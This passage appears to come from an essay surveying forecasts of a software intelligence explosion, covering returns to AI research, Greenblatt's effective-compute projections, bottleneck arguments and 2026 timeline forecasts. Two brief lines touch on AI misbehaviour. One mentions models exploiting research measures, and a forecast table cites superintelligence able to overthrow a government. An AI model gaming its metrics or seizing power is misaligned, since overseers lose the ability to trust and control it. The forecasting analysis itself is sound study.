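| Tadepalli | Mainly the compute needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

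Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4 without a central figure. Most central estimates are above one, but only the estimate for language models has a range entirely above one. These figures cover a period when people did the research and compute was growing quickly, so they may not hold for AI researchers with a fixed number of chips.

Tadepalli also objects that the standard model, with its single r, treats a large enough crowd of weak researchers as a substitute for a brilliant one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research a unit of compute produces on tasks AI can already do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

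An intelligence explosion requires both AI's capability and its efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster but has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can take on more tasks, but the company running it has to spread the same chips across all of them.

To estimate capability, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks in METR's collection. On these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of one. The return on efficiency is only 1.07, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and laboratory staff about 2.4-fold.

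Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both returns were above one in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which could stop an explosion even if both returns were above one.

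The more informative result is that the return on efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. The recent speed-up in METR's time horizons raises only the return on capability, so it adds less to the case for an explosion than its size suggests. The growth rate of efficiency matters much more, and estimates of it vary widely. If Epoch AI's best guess for training methods, a tenfold gain each year, also applied to running models, the return on efficiency would be about 2.7. At the bottom of Epoch AI's range, a twofold gain each year, it would be 0.8.

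Some measured efficiency gains might disappear if compute stopped growing, because some methods, like the transformer, help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers how much this matters. If a company discovers such a method and then builds much bigger computers, part of the later gain comes from the computers. A study that compares methods developed several years apart could credit the whole gain to research.

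Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for an explosion, but only slightly, because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months. Training compute grows only about 1.5-fold in three months, so the effect has little time to build. This reply depends on a guess about how companies measure this progress, and Davidson asks them to publish the data.

Forecasts of an explosion's size rest on even weaker inputs. A reader commenting on *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* objects that half the inputs to one key estimate were guesses from five laboratory employees, and worries that people will mistake the formal presentation for evidence. This is a fair criticism of the precise numbers, but it does not affect the basic condition that r must exceed one.

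### What ten times more effective compute buys

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt tries to express growth in effective compute in terms of researchers. He guesses that once AI matches top human experts, a tenfold gain in effective compute could yield three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more able.

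The standard deviations refer to the spread of ability within a profession. In a field of two million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, someone four above ranks 63rd, and the best person is about five above.

Greenblatt's median forecast is six tenfold gains in the first year after AI fully automates AI research, if the company goes as fast as it can. The table shows what their combined effect would be.

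| | At full automation | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running at once | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50 times | 200 times |
| Ability in most research fields | Slightly below the best people | About 6 standard deviations above the best people |

The AI's lead over the best person in a field would then be larger than that person's lead over the median. Greenblatt's forecast still assumes logarithmic returns, since every tenfold gain adds the same 1.2 standard deviations. The forecast is dramatic because Greenblatt expects enough tenfold gains in one year to match about five years of recent progress. Greenblatt and Ord could therefore agree that returns are logarithmic and still expect very different futures.

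The evidence for 1.2 standard deviations is thin, and Greenblatt calls the exercise speculative. GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams that people also take, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 were each about one standard deviation better than the last in competitive programming and on the AIME mathematics exam. But models have done much better on exams and in contests than in ordinary work, so the gain in research ability may be smaller.

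Extra ability could also stop mattering at some point. Greenblatt notes that the best AI researchers seem far more productive than typical ones, so there is no sign of diminishing returns within the human range. But going six standard deviations beyond the best person is a larger step than going from the median to the best, and nobody has data on that range.

Redwood Research has also estimated that software progress rises with staff speed to the power 0.55 when compute for experiments is fixed. Three times as many copies running at 1.25 times the speed would give a company 3.75 times the research labour, which would roughly double its research speed. In the small model, that makes k about 0.32, barely above the illustrative b of 0.3. Whether growth accelerates might then depend on how much the gain in ability adds, which is the least certain part of the estimate.

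### The case for bottlenecks

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. On a scale where a self-sustaining loop has a strength of one, today's loop would score 0.1 to 0.2, far below the estimates of r in the table. The two may not measure quite the same thing, because Naam expects diminishing returns at every step from compute to better AI, even if AI did all the research, whereas researchers usually calculate r from two overall growth rates. Naam also says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change the conclusion.

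Running millions of copies of an AI model may help less than Greenblatt suggests. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (Naam, 2026) concludes that large groups of agents solve many problems faster, but that adding agents does much less to help them solve harder problems. On the hardest problems, the gains may stop altogether. This fits METR's finding that GPT-5 failed some tasks on every attempt. However, Naam's evidence concerns copies of today's models, while Greenblatt expects the copies to become more capable.

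Nathan Lambert expects much faster engineering without an explosion. *Lossy self-improvement*, on his blog Interconnects, argues that as companies put more compute and agents into a problem, they lose more of the effort to friction and repetition. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large groups of chips. He thinks this would make experiments far easier, but that the resulting models would not be dramatically different. Good ideas would become more valuable relative to good programming. In Tadepalli's terms, Lambert expects AI to become extremely efficient at part of the research while people still have to supply the rest.

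Eth and Davidson consider two physical bottlenecks. A fixed number of chips limits how many experiments a company can run at once, and each new model may take months to train. They argue that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. This argument holds only if small or short experiments remain a good guide to how large models behave, and sometimes they aren't.

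Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the loop may exist but sees too little evidence that it would run for long. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Erdil says a software-only explosion requires many tenfold gains in how efficiently AI uses a fixed pool of compute and data before progress stalls. Erdil gives such an explosion a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years.

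### Patel's change of mind

The Limitless Podcast reports that Patel earlier estimated a 60% chance by 2040 of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, an essay dated 13 November, that even early in 2026 superintelligence seemed at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027.

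The main reason is AI's progress in mathematics, where it went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. Patel argues that AI research suits today's models even better. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of solved problems may interest them only a little. AI companies mostly want cheaper or better models, and they will use a method that works even if nobody understands why. A system that tries thousands of ideas and borrows from neighbouring fields could therefore make rapid progress without a major new theory.

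Patel gives the transformer as an example of a discovery that AI might have made sooner. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, told Patel that people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had identified its central technique, attention, before the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer.

Patel also points to METR's assessment of Anthropic and to spending inside OpenAI. Between the start of summer and the end of August, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use went from spending about $1,000 a day on coding agents to more than $7,000. The researchers evidently find the agents useful, or at least OpenAI lets them experiment freely. But a sevenfold rise in spending could come with only a small rise in research speed.

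*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers a critic, Cindy Wu, who argues that the hard part of AI research is defining a measure that models can't exploit. Patel says researchers already have several good ones, such as prediction loss on unseen text, which is easy to check. He adds that a company could also measure how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game.

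Wu also doubts that AI could simply automate the production of training data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better model designs did. Patel thinks this favors automation, because most of the gains came from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

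The comparison with mathematics is weaker for training methods that researchers can test only on large, expensive models. Patel's examples also don't show whether AI can choose the right questions. Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This is a good reply if a long series of well-defined improvements can produce better AI, but a weaker one if progress on a fixed number of chips requires a new way of learning.

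### Current forecasts

Forecasts made within two weeks of each other in November 2026 differ widely, partly because they concern different events. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives the shortest timeline. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view, which assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027.

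| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | More than 50% |
| Erdil | The same event | About 20% |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

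Erdil and Kokotajlo don't consider the gap between 20% and 50% very large, and both think either figure is high enough to need serious planning. But Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that year that can beat any video game sold on Steam and can control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. These predictions will be a useful early test, although Erdil could easily be right about both tasks and still wrong about an explosion soon afterwards.

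Besides an estimate of r, each forecast depends on when AI can do all the research, how strong the loop is at that point, and how many tenfold gains remain before the loop runs out. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about at least the timing and the loop's strength. An r of 1.1 would technically count as an explosion, but growth would accelerate so gradually that a limit on chips or data might end it before anyone noticed much change.

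### Fast laboratories and a slow economy

Most of these forecasts concern what AI will be able to do. Even Davidson's 2.9-year period ends when AI could readily automate every cognitive task, which may be long before companies have automated those tasks. AI could progress very fast in the laboratory while the rest of the economy changes slowly.

Progress in the laboratory and change in the economy also need different evidence. For the laboratory, the most relevant measures are the growth of software efficiency, the effect of AI on the pace of research and the amount of compute that experiments need. Merali's trials with consultants are weak evidence here, because their short assignments hardly resemble the work of an AI company that can reorganise itself around its own models. For the economy, the trials matter much more, along with how often clients accept AI's work, how many companies use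 it and whether productivity is rising. METR's findings about Anthropic don't show how quickly a hospital or a building firm can change.

Weak productivity statistics are poor evidence against an explosion in AI research. Patel accepts that current models are worse than people at almost everything: GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't replace a video editor. In Patel's account, AI first becomes very good at the narrow job of AI research. It then makes as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which produces AI with much broader abilities. Economic data would show little until near the end.

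Even after that, other limits would remain. In the interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, either Erdil or Tamay Besiroglu compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which involved more than an increase in horsepower. Agriculture, transport, law and finance also changed, and people moved to cities. The speaker expects very capable AI to be, likewise, one of many changes.

The comparison with steam engines may understate how much AI could do. Steam engines couldn't design railways or draft company law, while AI that outperforms every expert could help with most of the accompanying changes. Suppose a company needs three years to reorganise around AI, half for planning and software and half for legal approval and building work. If AI makes the first half ten times as fast, the reorganisation still takes about 20 months. Shortening it much further would require faster government approval or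 robots that speed up the building work.

Redwood Research expects fewer such delays at the top of the range. Greenblatt gives about even odds that the AI in the table, with 20 million very fast copies, could within a year develop technology as transformative as assembling materials atom by atom. Such technology would quickly change even the physical economy, but the forecast assumes that thinking is the main obstacle in most fields. It may not be in drug development or farming, where progress also has to wait for trials and crop seasons.

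Laboratories can keep raising their spending on compute only while customers or investors pay for it. If usefulness in ordinary work rises too slowly to support that spending, growth in compute will slow and laboratories will depend more on better software. A strong enough software loop could sustain progress on existing chips, but with r below one, progress would slow along with the spending.
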